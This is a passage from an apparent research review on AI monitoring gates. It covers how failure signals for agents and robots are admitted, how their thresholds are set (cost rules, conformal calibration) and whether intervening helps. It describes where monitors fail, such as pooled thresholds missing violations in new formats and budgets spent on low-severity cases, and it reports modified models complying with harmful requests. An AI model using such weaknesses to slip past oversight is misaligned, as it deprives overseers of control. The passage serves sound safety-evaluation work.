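A signal can also describe a whole model before anyone uses it. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a check for models that no longer have intact safety training. The check runs 16 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless in each pair. It then takes the difference between the average activations for the harmful and harmless prompts and divides it by their typical spread. A model passes if this separation is above 3.5. Because a high separation means safety, its sign must be reversed to use it as a safety signal.

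Messenger tested 14 models and gave each of them 20 harmful requests to see how many it would comply with. The correlation between separation and compliance was −0.546. Fisher's method gives an interval for it:

½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) ± 1.96/√(n − 3).

With r = −0.546 and n = 14, the Fisher transformation gives a 95% interval of −0.83 to −0.02 for r, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. The rank correlation, −0.42, was not statistically significant.

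Two of the models passed the first check, with separations of 4.54 and 5.45, although they complied with 100% and 97% of the harmful requests. A second check, which compares a model with a trusted copy of the original, flagged only one of them. The first check correctly flagged Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was labelled a standard model but complied with 95% of the requests.

The AUC is more favourable. If failure means complying with at least 75% of the requests, eight models fail, and the other six complied with 57% or less. Pairing each failing model with each of the other six gives 48 pairs, and the failing model has the lower separation in 44 of them. The AUC is therefore 0.92, with an interval of roughly 0.76 to 1, and by this measure the signal would pass an admission threshold of 0.65.

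I wouldn't rely on it, though. The model with a separation of 4.54 counts as correctly ranked only because the lowest of the six better-behaved models scored 4.55. Messenger resampled the 16 prompt pairs and found 95% intervals with a median width of 3.4, so a gap of 0.01 is meaningless. Several of the models are also variants of one another, so there are fewer than 14 independent cases.

### Which kinds of signal pass

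The confidence a research agent states after finishing its task passed most clearly. Its lowest AUC across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark was 0.74, on the 157 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. If we count each question once and assume that about a third of the answers were right, the 95% interval is roughly 0.67 to 0.82, still above 0.65. The evidence doesn't support using stated confidence as an alarm midway through the task.

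Trained failure predictors for robots probably pass too, including on new tasks. *SAFE* compares AUCs without giving confidence intervals, but an AUC of 0.78 would pass with only 25 failures and 25 successes if they were independent. Results on a physical robot were weak, which is a reason to repeat the test on the machine that will use the signal. Unfamiliarity scores pass on familiar tasks but are less reliable on new ones. Token entropy mostly fails, both for robot arms and for research agents that have not finished their task.

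Hand-written checks need the same test as other signals. Xu's strongest check has an AUC interval of 0.58 to 0.64, so it would fail a threshold of 0.65 even though it separates the two groups clearly better than chance.

These results don't support ranking the signals across studies. The AUC of 0.85 for finished research runs and the AUC of 0.78 for robot arms come from different tasks, and neither is comparable with PrefixGuard's areas under the precision-recall curve. *SAFE*'s physical-robot test had 30 successes and 30 failures per task, and 43% of Xu's browser sample was broken. Failures would be rarer in normal use, so a smaller share of alarms would be correct.

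Few of the studies report whether a signal can pick out the bad attempt among several at the same task. *SAFE*'s SimplerEnv results, with an AUC of 0.85, come close to reporting this.

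## Choosing the level at which the system acts

A signal that passes the admission test still needs an operating threshold. In the five-case example, a threshold of 0.8 missed one of the two collisions, while 0.35 caught both but also stopped the robot in a harmless case. A team can choose between them by weighing how serious a missed collision is compared with an unnecessary stop, or by setting a limit on misses, false alarms or reviews.

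### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

If the score is a calibrated probability, the costs of the two mistakes determine the threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives it by comparing expected costs. Let p be the probability of failure, c_FP the cost of a needless intervention and c_FN the cost of a missed failure. Acting then costs (1 − p)c_FP on average, and doing nothing costs p·c_FN. Acting is cheaper when

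p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a collision is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should brake whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 1/51, or about 0.02. This threshold is low because preventing one collision makes up for 50 needless stops.

This assumes that braking always prevents the collision. Elkan's general version gives each of the four possible outcomes its own cost. If leaving a harmless case alone costs nothing, the rule becomes

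p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN − c_TP),

where c_TP is the cost that remains when the gate fires on a real failure. If braking prevents half the damage, c_TP is 25 and the threshold rises to 1/26, or about 0.04. If braking prevents none of it, c_TP is 50, the threshold is 1, and the robot shouldn't brake at all. The team therefore needs an estimate of how well the intervention works before it can finish the calculation.

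The cost of the intervention itself is also easy to leave out. Elkan criticises a well-known loan dataset that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same after either refusal. Similarly, human review of an agent's command takes the same time whether or not the command is dangerous. If a review costs 1 and prevents a harm of 5, both c_FP and c_TP are 1 and the threshold is 1/5. Leaving the review out of c_TP gives 1/6.

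Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, approving a fraudulent purchase loses the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. With these numbers, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, but a $5,000 purchase if it is above about 2%.

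All of this fails if p is wrong, and a change in base rate is enough to make it wrong. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

Suppose a team trained a classifier on data in which half the cases were failures, and it gives a new case a 0.9 probability of failure, or odds of 9. If only one case in 1,000 is a failure in normal use, the base-rate odds drop from 1 to 1/999. The new odds are 9/999, so the probability of failure is about 0.9%, and a robot with a threshold of 2% should keep going. The correction is valid only if failures and harmless cases each look the same as they did in the training data and just their proportions have changed.

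Some classifiers produce scores that rank cases well but are poor estimates of probability. For these, Elkan recommends choosing the threshold from data by adding up the harm from errors at each candidate threshold. If 10 of 1,000 cases are failures and the rates from the five-case example hold, a threshold of 0.8 misses 5 collisions. A threshold of 0.35 misses none but causes 330 needless stops. The lower threshold is better if a collision is more than 66 times as bad as a needless stop. A real calculation would need far more than five cases.

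### Limiting false alarms or reviews

People may not agree on how bad a collision is, so many teams cap the false positive rate instead. With a 1% cap, the team finds a threshold that at most 1% of its harmless held-out cases exceed, then measures how many failures score above it. PrefixGuard capped false alarms at about 10% of successful runs. The cap and the signal together determine the detection rate, so if it is too low, the team needs a better signal or a looser cap.

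Anthropic reports a 0.4% false positive rate for Claude Code's two-stage reviewer, meaning that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. Anthropic doesn't explain how it determined which calls were harmless, and its employees may use the agent differently from its customers.

As with the probe for high-stakes conversations, a low base rate can make most alarms false even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose a gate detects 90% of failures and fires on 1% of harmless cases, and one case in 1,000 is a failure. Out of 100,000 cases, it fires on 90 of the 100 failures and on 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases, so only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are true. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase that share only to about 9%. To make half the alarms true while still detecting 90% of failures, the team would have to cut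 the false positive rate to about 0.09%.

A gate can be worth having even if only 8% of its alarms are true. If one collision is as bad as 50 needless stops, preventing 90 collisions justifies up to 4,500 needless stops, and the gate causes 999. But a gate that is worthwhile overall can still raise some alarms that aren't. The same comparison applies to each case separately, so cases just above the threshold should also have at least a 2% chance of failure. People may also stop taking alarms seriously when 11 out of 12 are false, which would make the true ones less useful.

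A cap on the rate doesn't limit the number of alarms, which grows with traffic. If reviewers can check only 100 cases a day, the team can send them the 100 with the highest scores. This fixes the workload and requires no labels or probabilities, but it doesn't limit false alarms or missed failures. On a day with 5 failures, the reviewers spend most of their time on harmless cases, and on a day with 500, at least 400 failures go unreviewed. If each case needs an immediate decision, the team can't wait for the day's ranking and has to estimate the cutoff from earlier days.

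### A threshold from 99 harmless runs

A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on a small sample may give more on new cases. Conformal calibration uses ranks to correct for this. Suppose a team has recorded 99 harmless robot runs and wants the gate to fire on at most 5% of future harmless runs. The team reduces each run to one number, such as the highest risk score reached, and sorts the 99 numbers. It sets the threshold at the 95th smallest, and the gate fires on any run that scores higher.

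Suppose a new harmless run joins the 99 and is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It then has a 5% chance of being in the top five. It can exceed the 95th smallest of the other runs only if it is in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This limit doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the signal is.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, write the same rule as a p-value. For a new case with score s and n harmless calibration scores,

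p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1),

and the gate fires if this is at most the target α. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, it fires when no more than four calibration scores are as high as the new one. This p-value is not the probability that the case is a failure. It measures how unusual the score would be for a harmless case.

With n harmless runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% target needs at least 19 runs and a 1% target at least 99. With only that many runs, the threshold is the highest score among them.

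The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely. Exchangeability usually holds if the team draws the calibration runs at random from the conditions in which the robot will work. It fails if the robot moves to another building, or if the team updates the model without collecting new scores. It also fails if the team trains the signal on the calibration runs, because the signal will probably give those runs lower scores than new harmless runs.

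Bista and colleagues set a phishing detector's threshold using legitimate emails from one public collection, with a target false positive rate of 1%. On legitimate emails from a different collection, the rate was 2.1%.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the team might have collected. For continuous scores, the actual false positive rate of a single threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95, so 95% of such thresholds have a rate between about 1.7% and 10%. A larger calibration set narrows this range. In Bista and colleagues' experiment with a 1% target, the standard deviation of the false positive rate fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 calibration emails to 0.2 with 1,000, the minimum they recommend.

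### Coarse scores

This calculation doesn't use failures, so it doesn't limit how many the gate misses. Bista and colleagues' main comparison shows how serious that can be. They tested three detectors of phishing and spam, with a target false positive rate of 1%. They trained one, a small language model called BERT, for the task, and asked the other two, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for a probability.

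| Detector | Threshold from | False positive rate | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Validation set | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT | Conformal calibration | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Validation set | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal calibration | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Validation set | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal calibration | 0.1% | 56.4% |

GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so many emails tied. Moving the threshold by one step changed the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1.5%, and no threshold gave a rate in between. Conformal calibration therefore had to use the lower rate, and the detector missed almost half of the unwanted emails. Bista and colleagues say they would reject it for this use. When they averaged three randomised answers per email, they got 105 different scores, and the detector caught 73.2% of unwanted emails at a false positive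 rate of 0.5%.

The comparison probably makes ordinary thresholds look worse than they are. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so a 1% target allows 17 false alarms. If Claude's true false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold was about 4%, as on the test set, we would expect about 68, and chance alone would almost never produce as few as 17. The two sets may have differed, or the software may have chosen the threshold without counting all the emails whose scores tied with it. In the second case, handling ties correctly would have fixed much of the problem without conformal calibration.

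### Limiting missed failures

A team that cares more about misses can apply the same argument to failures. With 19 recorded failures and a target miss rate of 5%, it sets the gate to fire at or above the lowest failure score. A new failure has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lower than all 19 and being missed.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), Luo, Zhao and colleagues use this to tune warning systems for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects. A poor signal doesn't break the guarantee, but it causes more false alarms, because a single failure with a very low score lowers the threshold. In many of their set-ups, the warning system fired on less than 1% of safe cases.

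Failures are scarce, which limits how low the target miss rate can be. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrates a warning system for a quadcopter on 25 unsafe flights, so the lowest miss rate it can enforce is 1/26, or 3.8%. Adding safe flights to the data reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee.

A limit of 5% based on 19 failures seems too good to be true, and it is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a fixed gate catches all 30 of 30 failures. If its true miss rate were 10%, it would still do this 4% of the time. In general, when an event hasn't happened in n independent cases, the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level solves (1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly

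rate = 3/n.

If a system catches all 30 failures in a test, its miss rate could therefore still be about 10%. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% takes about 60 failures with no misses. The same formula applies to false alarms, so a robot that has had none in 300 harmless runs could still have a false alarm rate of 1%.

Luo and colleagues explain that the conformal limit covers the chance of missing one future failure, averaged over the calibration data the team might have drawn, while the 3/n rule applies to the gate the team actually has. They argue that the average is enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, whose misses could be correlated. This could happen if the cars share a threshold, for example. If the 19 failures were unusually easy to detect, that threshold is too high in every car.

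### Other losses and stronger guarantees

Counting misses treats a scratched shelf like an injured person. Conformal risk control works with any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the gate becomes more cautious. For a gate, this could be the severity of the harm that it lets through. With n labelled calibration cases, the team picks the highest threshold at which

(total loss on the calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

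With 99 cases and α = 0.05, the severities that the gate lets through can add up to at most 4. The expected loss on a new case is then at most 0.05. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that this expectation, too, is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. It shows that standard conformal prediction is the special case in which each loss is either 0 or 1.

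The total loss discussed earlier does not meet the condition that more caution never increases the loss, because a lower threshold prevents harm but adds needless stops. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition, the true risk can exceed the target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that can both rise and fall as caution increases.

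*Learn then Test* (2021) avoids the condition by treating each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets out the steps:

1. For each candidate, assume that its true risk is at or above the limit α.
2. Calculate its average loss R on m calibration cases, and from that a p-value such as exp(−2m(α − R)²), which applies when R is below α.
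3. Keep the candidates that pass after a correction for the number of tests, such as Bonferroni's.

If the team allows an error rate of δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold it keeps has a risk below α. This guarantee covers the actual thresholds, so it would suit the company with the fleet better than one about an average.

The stronger guarantee needs more data, and the choice of p-value matters a lot. Suppose a gate fires on 35 of 1,000 harmless cases and the limit is 5%. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.64, which is no evidence that the gate meets the limit. Each case either triggers a false alarm or doesn't, so an exact binomial calculation is also possible, and it gives a p-value below 0.02.

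The table compares the methods.

| Method | What the team needs | What it gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost rule | Calibrated probabilities and agreed costs | The lowest expected cost |
| Cap from held-out data | Harmless cases | A false positive rate near the target, with no formal guarantee |
| Review budget | Scores and a number of reviews | A fixed workload |
| Conformal calibration | Exchangeable harmless cases, or exchangeable failures | An average limit on false alarms, or on misses |
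| Conformal risk control | Exchangeable labelled cases and a loss that never rises with caution | An average limit on that loss |
| Learn Then Test | Independent labelled cases and a list of thresholds | A limit that holds with a chosen level of confidence |

### A perfect AUC and a badly spent budget

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tests a gate whose budget is too small to act on every real violation. A workspace assistant receives requests to read, delete or otherwise use a resource. The requests come in pairs that ask for the same operation on the same resource, but in one the user has granted access to that resource, and in the other to a different one. The severity of a violation depends on the operation, so an unauthorised delete counts as more severe than an unauthorised read, although nothing is actually deleted in the test.

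The gate blocks the 10% of requests with the highest scores, sends the next 10% to a human and allows the rest. The test set has 384 pairs, or 768 requests, and half of these requests are violations. The gate can intervene on only about 150 requests, so even a perfect gate would allow more than half of the violations.

Several scores were compared under this rule. Some came from a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, at the end of the prompt. Another was the model's own output score, which measured how strongly it favoured answering "block" over "allow". The loss combines the harm that gets through with a penalty for needless interventions.

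| Score | Mean loss | Share of harm missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, every request allowed | 5.010 | 100% |
| Probe for violations | 3.334 | 67% |
| Requested action only | 3.176 | 62% |
| Probe trained on the cost of the violation | 2.520 | 50% |
| Probe for violations × severity | 2.155 | 43% |
| Prompt text classifier × severity | 2.032 | 41% |
| Output score × severity | 1.744 | 35% |
| Correct answer × severity (the optimum) | 1.740 | 35% |

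The probe for violations had an AUC of 1.000, so it ranked every violation above every permitted request. Its loss was still slightly higher than that of a score based only on the requested action, regardless of permissions. The probe did not account for a delete being more severe than a read, so low-severity violations used up much of the budget. Multiplying its score by the severity of the operation lowered the AUC to 0.954 but cut the loss from 3.334 to 2.155.

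A made-up example with four requests shows how both can happen:

| Request | Probe score | Severity | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised read | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Unauthorised delete | 0.90 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Authorised delete | 0.20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Authorised read | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the gate can stop only one request, ranking by probe score stops the unauthorised read and misses a harm of 10, while ranking by the product stops the unauthorised delete and misses a harm of 1. But the product ranks the authorised delete above the unauthorised read, so the AUC drops from 1 to 0.75. If the probe score were a calibrated probability, the product would be the expected harm, which is the right quantity for ranking when all interventions have equal downsides and work equally well.

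The size of the effect depends on how many violations there are relative to the intervention budget. If only 5% of requests were violations, a gate with an AUC of 1.000 could act on all of them within its 20% budget, and ranking them by severity would matter only for deciding which to block and which to send to a human. Violations should be much rarer than 50% in normal use, but real signals also rank many harmless cases too high, so the gate uses some of its budget on those.

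The output score is near-optimal, so the probe is unnecessary in this task. This is unsurprising because the prompt contained a direct question about whether the request was authorised, and Qwen had perfect accuracy on every preliminary check. Erramilli added the output score and the text classifier after seeing the first results, so they are follow-up comparisons and not independent confirmation.

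### One threshold for several groups

The 768 requests fall into four equal groups. One has operations and prompt formats from the probe's training data. The other three have a new operation (delete), a new format (XML), or both. Within each group, the probe scored every violation higher than every permitted request. But its scores were on different scales in different groups, and the gate used one cutoff for all of them.

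Deletes in familiar formats received 63.2% of the interventions and deletes in the new format received 18.4%, although the two groups were the same size and had the same kind of violation. Among deletes in the new format, the activation-based gate caught 29.2% of the violations, while the gate that used the output score caught 69.8%. The activation-based gate's loss on these deletes was 5.007, compared with 3.059 for the score based only on the requested action.

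An overall AUC of 1.000 doesn't rule out this problem. Suppose violations score 0.8 to 0.9 in a familiar format and 0.3 to 0.4 in a new one, while permitted requests always score below 0.2. Every violation still ranks above every permitted request, but a threshold of 0.5 misses all the violations in the new format.

A conformal threshold has the same weakness if the team pools its calibration data. If the false positive rate is 0% in one building and 10% in an equally busy one, the average is 5%, so the gate meets a 5% target even though the second building gets all the false alarms.

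The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Statisticians call the conformal version Mondrian conformal prediction, and Luo and colleagues use it to treat unsafe cases as their own category. Separate thresholds can still hold every group to the same standard. If the scores were calibrated probabilities in every group, the cost rule would give the same threshold for all of them. Different thresholds on the raw scores only correct for differences in scale between groups.

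Each group then needs its own data. Four buildings with a 1% target need at least 99 harmless runs each, and Bista and colleagues' recommendation of 1,000 would apply to each building. Erramilli couldn't test this remedy because the calibration data contained no deletes or XML prompts. The same problem arises for a deployed gate whenever a new kind of request appears. Bista and colleagues suggest full human review until there are enough calibration cases, which is practical for a new group only if the group is small or the reviewers have time.

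## Testing whether acting on the signal helps

A gate with a good signal and a sensible threshold can still make things worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict when an agent would fail. Its AUC on new tasks was 0.94. They then connected it to a gate that undid the agent's last action and made the agent try again whenever the model predicted failure. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to about 38%.

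The admission test can show that a signal predicts failure when nobody intervenes, but not that acting on the signal prevents failure, because the test's labels come from runs that the gate left alone. By the time an alarm sounds, the robot may be unable to recover, or the correction may be clumsy. Every false alarm also interrupts a run that was going well.

To test the second claim, a team has to compare similar situations with and without the intervention. In a simulator, it can run each scene both ways and count the pairs in which the outcome changed. The team can't replay events on real streets or with real users, and a successful intervention there hides the failure it prevented. In live use, the team can instead randomly choose whether the gate is active on each run. If the gate halves a 1% failure rate, the team needs about 4,700 runs with the gate and 4,700 without it to have an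 80% chance of detecting the difference. Switching the gate off at random is acceptable only where failures do little damage.

### A placebo for a robot

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, ran a paired test of this kind at University College London. They used the robot model π₀.₅, with its weights frozen, on four simulated tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, rotating a QR code, placing one object to the left of another, and placing one object to the right of another.

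The monitor waits until a run has lasted at least 100 steps and about 20% longer than the time by which three quarters of successful runs finish, then fires if the arm's motion collapses. On the hammer task, it waits 148 steps. On 400 held-out seeds, each of which fixes a scene, it caught all 208 failures and fired on 18% of successes, for a J (detection rate minus false-alarm rate) of 0.82.

Elapsed time could explain much of this. If failed runs last until the time limit, an alarm that always sounds at step 148 would catch all of them too. It would fire on at most a quarter of the successful runs that the team used to set the wait.

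When the monitor fires, a small neural network takes over the arm for 40 steps and then hands control back. Its only input is the robot's 14 joint angles. It learned from rescues by a planner that had full access to the simulator. For three of the tasks, Sheng and colleagues replayed each of 175 rescues from the moment of the alarm, with and without the planner's help. They kept 87 and discarded the other 88, in which the robot had recovered without help.

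The main experiment had 972 pairs of runs per task, 3,888 in total.

| Task | Success without correction | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hammer | 54.0% | +13.5 | 9.4 to 17.7 |
| QR code | 60.8% | +0.6 | −2.9 to 4.2 |
| Place left | 38.3% | +2.3 | −1.0 to 5.6 |
| Place right | 34.0% | −0.8 | −4.3 to 2.5 |

The correction clearly helped on the hammer task but produced no detectable gain on the other three. Pooling all four tasks gives a gain of 3.9 points with an interval that excludes zero, which would look like a modest benefit on every task.

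Of the hammer runs that failed without correction, 63.5% succeeded with it. But π₀.₅ chooses its actions partly at random, and in 60% of hammer scenes, three uncorrected runs had mixed outcomes. Some of the failed runs would therefore have succeeded on a second try even without correction. To measure how many, Sheng and colleagues re-ran the same scenes without correction as a placebo. Of the cases that had failed, 43.2% succeeded on the re-run, so about two thirds of the apparent rescues needed no correction.

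The placebo also changes how we interpret the correction's apparent harm. Of the previously successful runs, 29.1% failed when re-run with the correction, but 36.8% failed when re-run without it.

### Rescues minus breakages

Let b be the success rate without the intervention, ρ the share of failures that it turns into successes, and β the share of successes that it turns into failures. Failures make up 1 − b of all runs, so rescues add ρ(1 − b) to the success rate. Breakages subtract βb. Therefore

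net effect = ρ(1 − b) − βb.

For the hammer task, this is 0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54 = 0.292 − 0.157 = 0.135, the 13.5 points in the table. In 1,000 runs, 460 of which fail without correction, the counts are:

| Second run | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With correction | 292 | 157 | +135 |
| Plain re-run | 199 | 199 | 0 |

The plain re-run has no net effect because the same policy succeeds equally often, on average, in both runs. Subtracting it therefore leaves the 13.5 points unchanged, but shows that they come from 93 more rescues and 42 fewer breakages than in the re-run. A team that tested its correction only on failed runs would count the 292 rescues but miss every breakage.

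The intervention helps if ρ/β is greater than b/(1 − b). For the hammer task, ρ/β is 2.18 and b/(1 − b) is 1.17, so it helps. The more reliable the system already is, the higher ρ/β must be. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, derive the same rule and apply it to a set of tasks on which π₀.₅ has 124 successes for every failure. On those tasks, an intervention that broke 1% of the successes would do more harm than good, even if it rescued every failure.

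Filtering out false alarms doesn't always help either. Suppose a second classifier cancels some alarms, and a share q of the cancelled ones would have recovered unaided. On average, each cancellation prevents qβ breakages and loses (1 − q)ρ rescues, so it helps only if q is above ρ/(ρ + β), or 68.6% for the hammer task. Sheng and colleagues built such a classifier with an AUC of 0.83, but q reached only 63.3% with their best filter. Even the best threshold chosen afterwards added just 0.8 points.

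### Comparing with a simple response

Sheng and colleagues also replaced both learned parts with simple rules. A timer fired at step 148, and a script moved the arm back to where it had been 120 steps earlier. This raised success on the hammer task by 15.3 points, against 13.5 for the trained network. Neither this round nor a second one found a detectable difference between the two. The team had decided in advance to call two methods equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference stayed within 5 points either way, and only one of four comparisons met that condition. The simple rules might be slightly better or worse than the learned parts, but the learned parts haven't shown any benefit over them.

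Interrupting the robot was not enough, since pausing the arm or making a fixed movement changed success by less than two points. Letting the planner with full simulator access act at every alarm lowered success by about 15 points, though the team lost the paired records for that test. The network had learned from rescues this planner produced, but providing good training examples did not make the planner a safe controller.

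Another option is to retry failed runs. Judging by the placebo result, a robot that could recognise a failure at the end of a run, reset the scene and try once more would rescue 43.2% of the 46% of runs that fail, a gain of 19.9 percentage points. That is more than the correction gained, but the robot would need a way to put the objects back, which the tested system didn't have.

Retreating also helped other robot models. Landeg and Tambe trained a small network to predict failure from a model's internal features and made the arm retrace its recent path when the prediction was high. On a set of long household tasks, three models' success rates rose from 61.0% to 68.4%, from 85.3% to 92.4%, and from 94.7% to 96.3%. On three sets of shorter tasks, the changes ranged from −0.4 to +5.1 percentage points. Landeg and Tambe compared each model with its own unassisted runs, so the gains are not just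 due to lucky re-runs. However, they did not test whether the gains came from the retreat itself or only from the chance to sample new actions.

A retreat can also do harm. In Sheng and colleagues' study, on the task of placing an object to the left, retreating turned successes into failures 12.6 points more often than a plain re-run did, although the interval is wide, from 0.8 to 24.2. A physical robot that retreats at the wrong moment could hit something.

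In *Body and Soul* (2026), a supervising model corrects a robot. The robot alone failed on 85 scenes. With the supervisor, it solved 37 of these but failed on 11 that it had solved alone. The supervisor had intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that stayed unsolved, so it had usually noticed a problem, but the new grasp or the retry failed. In one of the 11 newly failed scenes, the supervisor told the robot to fetch a spatula it was already using to stir corn.

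### What a false alarm costs

Success rates don't include the time that interventions take. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false alarms are acceptable if a robot responds to each alarm by stopping, resetting the scene and starting again. It assumes that a reset takes as long as ten typical successful runs.

Their robot failed on 13.7% of runs, so there were about 6.3 successes per failure. One monitor caught 88% of the failures, on average 87 steps before the time limit. Stopping that much earlier saves about 0.09 resets. A false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to reset and do the task again. The highest affordable false positive rate is therefore

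(0.88 × 0.09) / (6.3 × 1.24) ≈ 1%.

The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, although the team had tuned it for 5%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have to keep that rate to about 3% or less for intervening to help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested 15 combinations of monitor and test set. The monitor did well on the usual measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 combinations was clearly better than never intervening.

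These figures come from a setting where stopping early could save only time, because every failure was a run that reached the time limit. If failures broke objects or injured people, preventing them would justify many more false alarms.

The same study tested whether recovery was possible by saving the simulator's state every few steps and restarting from each saved point, which produced 128,340 alternative endings. In 32 of one model's 66 failures, the robot had no good chance of success from any saved point, whether it simply continued or first carried out a scripted recovery. An earlier alarm would not have helped in those runs without a better response.

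### How many pairs a test needs

Sheng and colleagues propose running 324 pairs before deployment and checking whether ρ/β exceeds b/(1 − b). The hammer task clearly passed this check on its first 324 pairs, with a ratio of 1.84 against a required 1.08. The QR task failed it on the first 324 pairs, with 1.31 against 1.72, but narrowly passed on all 972, with 1.61 against 1.55. The check was inconclusive for the other two tasks.

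This instability is what we should expect. If R is the share of all pairs that are rescues and B the share that are breakages, the standard error of the net effect is

√((R + B − (R − B)²) / n),

where n is the number of pairs. With the hammer task's values of 0.292 and 0.157, the 95% interval is about ±7 points for 324 pairs and ±4 for 972. Detecting a gain of 3 points with 80% probability would take about 3,900 pairs. A few hundred pairs can detect a large benefit or a disaster, but not a small improvement.

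Vasudev and colleagues recommend an even smaller pilot of 50 tasks. In their pilot, which used simulated household tasks in text form, the failure rate was 89%. The intervention rescued about 12% of failures and broke about 56% of successes, which gives a predicted gain of 4.7 points. On all 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. The predicted gain had the right sign, but at an 11% success rate, 50 tasks include only about five successes from which to estimate the breakage rate. Repeating the runs improves the estimate, but not as much as adding tasks.

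### Steering language-model agents

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) report the closest counterpart for language models in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They restarted 1,864 agent runs from each step before the last, inserted a corrective message and let the agent finish. They used four ways of writing the message, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, a classifier that combined 14 uncertainty measures detected failing runs with an AUC of up to 0.73.

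All four kinds of correction message lowered the average score of successful AppWorld runs when given at a random step. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other. Part of this loss may come from the effect that the robot placebo revealed, because a run with a perfect score can only stay the same or get worse when the agent repeats its later steps.

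Li, Duan and colleagues compared their final system with a placebo that went back to the same step and continued without a message. On household tasks, the system raised one agent's success by 10.7 points, 5.0 more than the placebo did. It raised the other agent's success by 25.9 points, 17.3 more than the placebo did.

The uncertainty measures that best identified failing runs were not the ones that best identified the step at which help would work, possibly because an agent can be most uncertain after it has made the decisive mistake. The measures' rankings on these two tasks had a correlation of −0.12 for one agent and −0.41 for the other.

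The final system therefore learned directly from the measured effect of each correction. It also capped the share of successful runs it interrupted, usually at between 5% and 30%. It improved on the uncorrected agent in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. On AppWorld, one agent succeeded on 69.0% of tasks alone, 73.4% with this system, and 69.3% when the system learned from failure labels instead.

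In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found the same on household tasks. Training the signal to predict how much intervening would help, instead of whether the agent would fail, reduced regret (the value lost through worse decisions) from 0.51 to 0.09. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems. Measuring the benefit also takes a lot of work, because someone has to run the agent again from many points.

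Vasudev and colleagues did not include a placebo, but their results allow a rough placebo comparison. They calculated what would happen if the gate intervened only on runs that fail without it. They also calculated the success rate from running the agent twice and always keeping the better answer. If both runs came from the unmodified agent, the second run is a placebo.

| Agent | Success alone | Failures rescued by intervening | Failures rescued by a second run |
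| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% | 16% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 11% | 31% |

Even with perfect failure prediction, the intervention rescued fewer runs than starting over. A second run uses more computation, and the agent needs some way to tell which answer is better. Starting over also can't undo an email that the first run sent, so it suits answering questions better than taking actions with lasting effects.

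Hand-written rules need the same comparison. *FIRE* (2026), which derives rules for coding agents from their past failures, dropped several broad rules about repetition and extra checking because they tended to trigger in runs that broke.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

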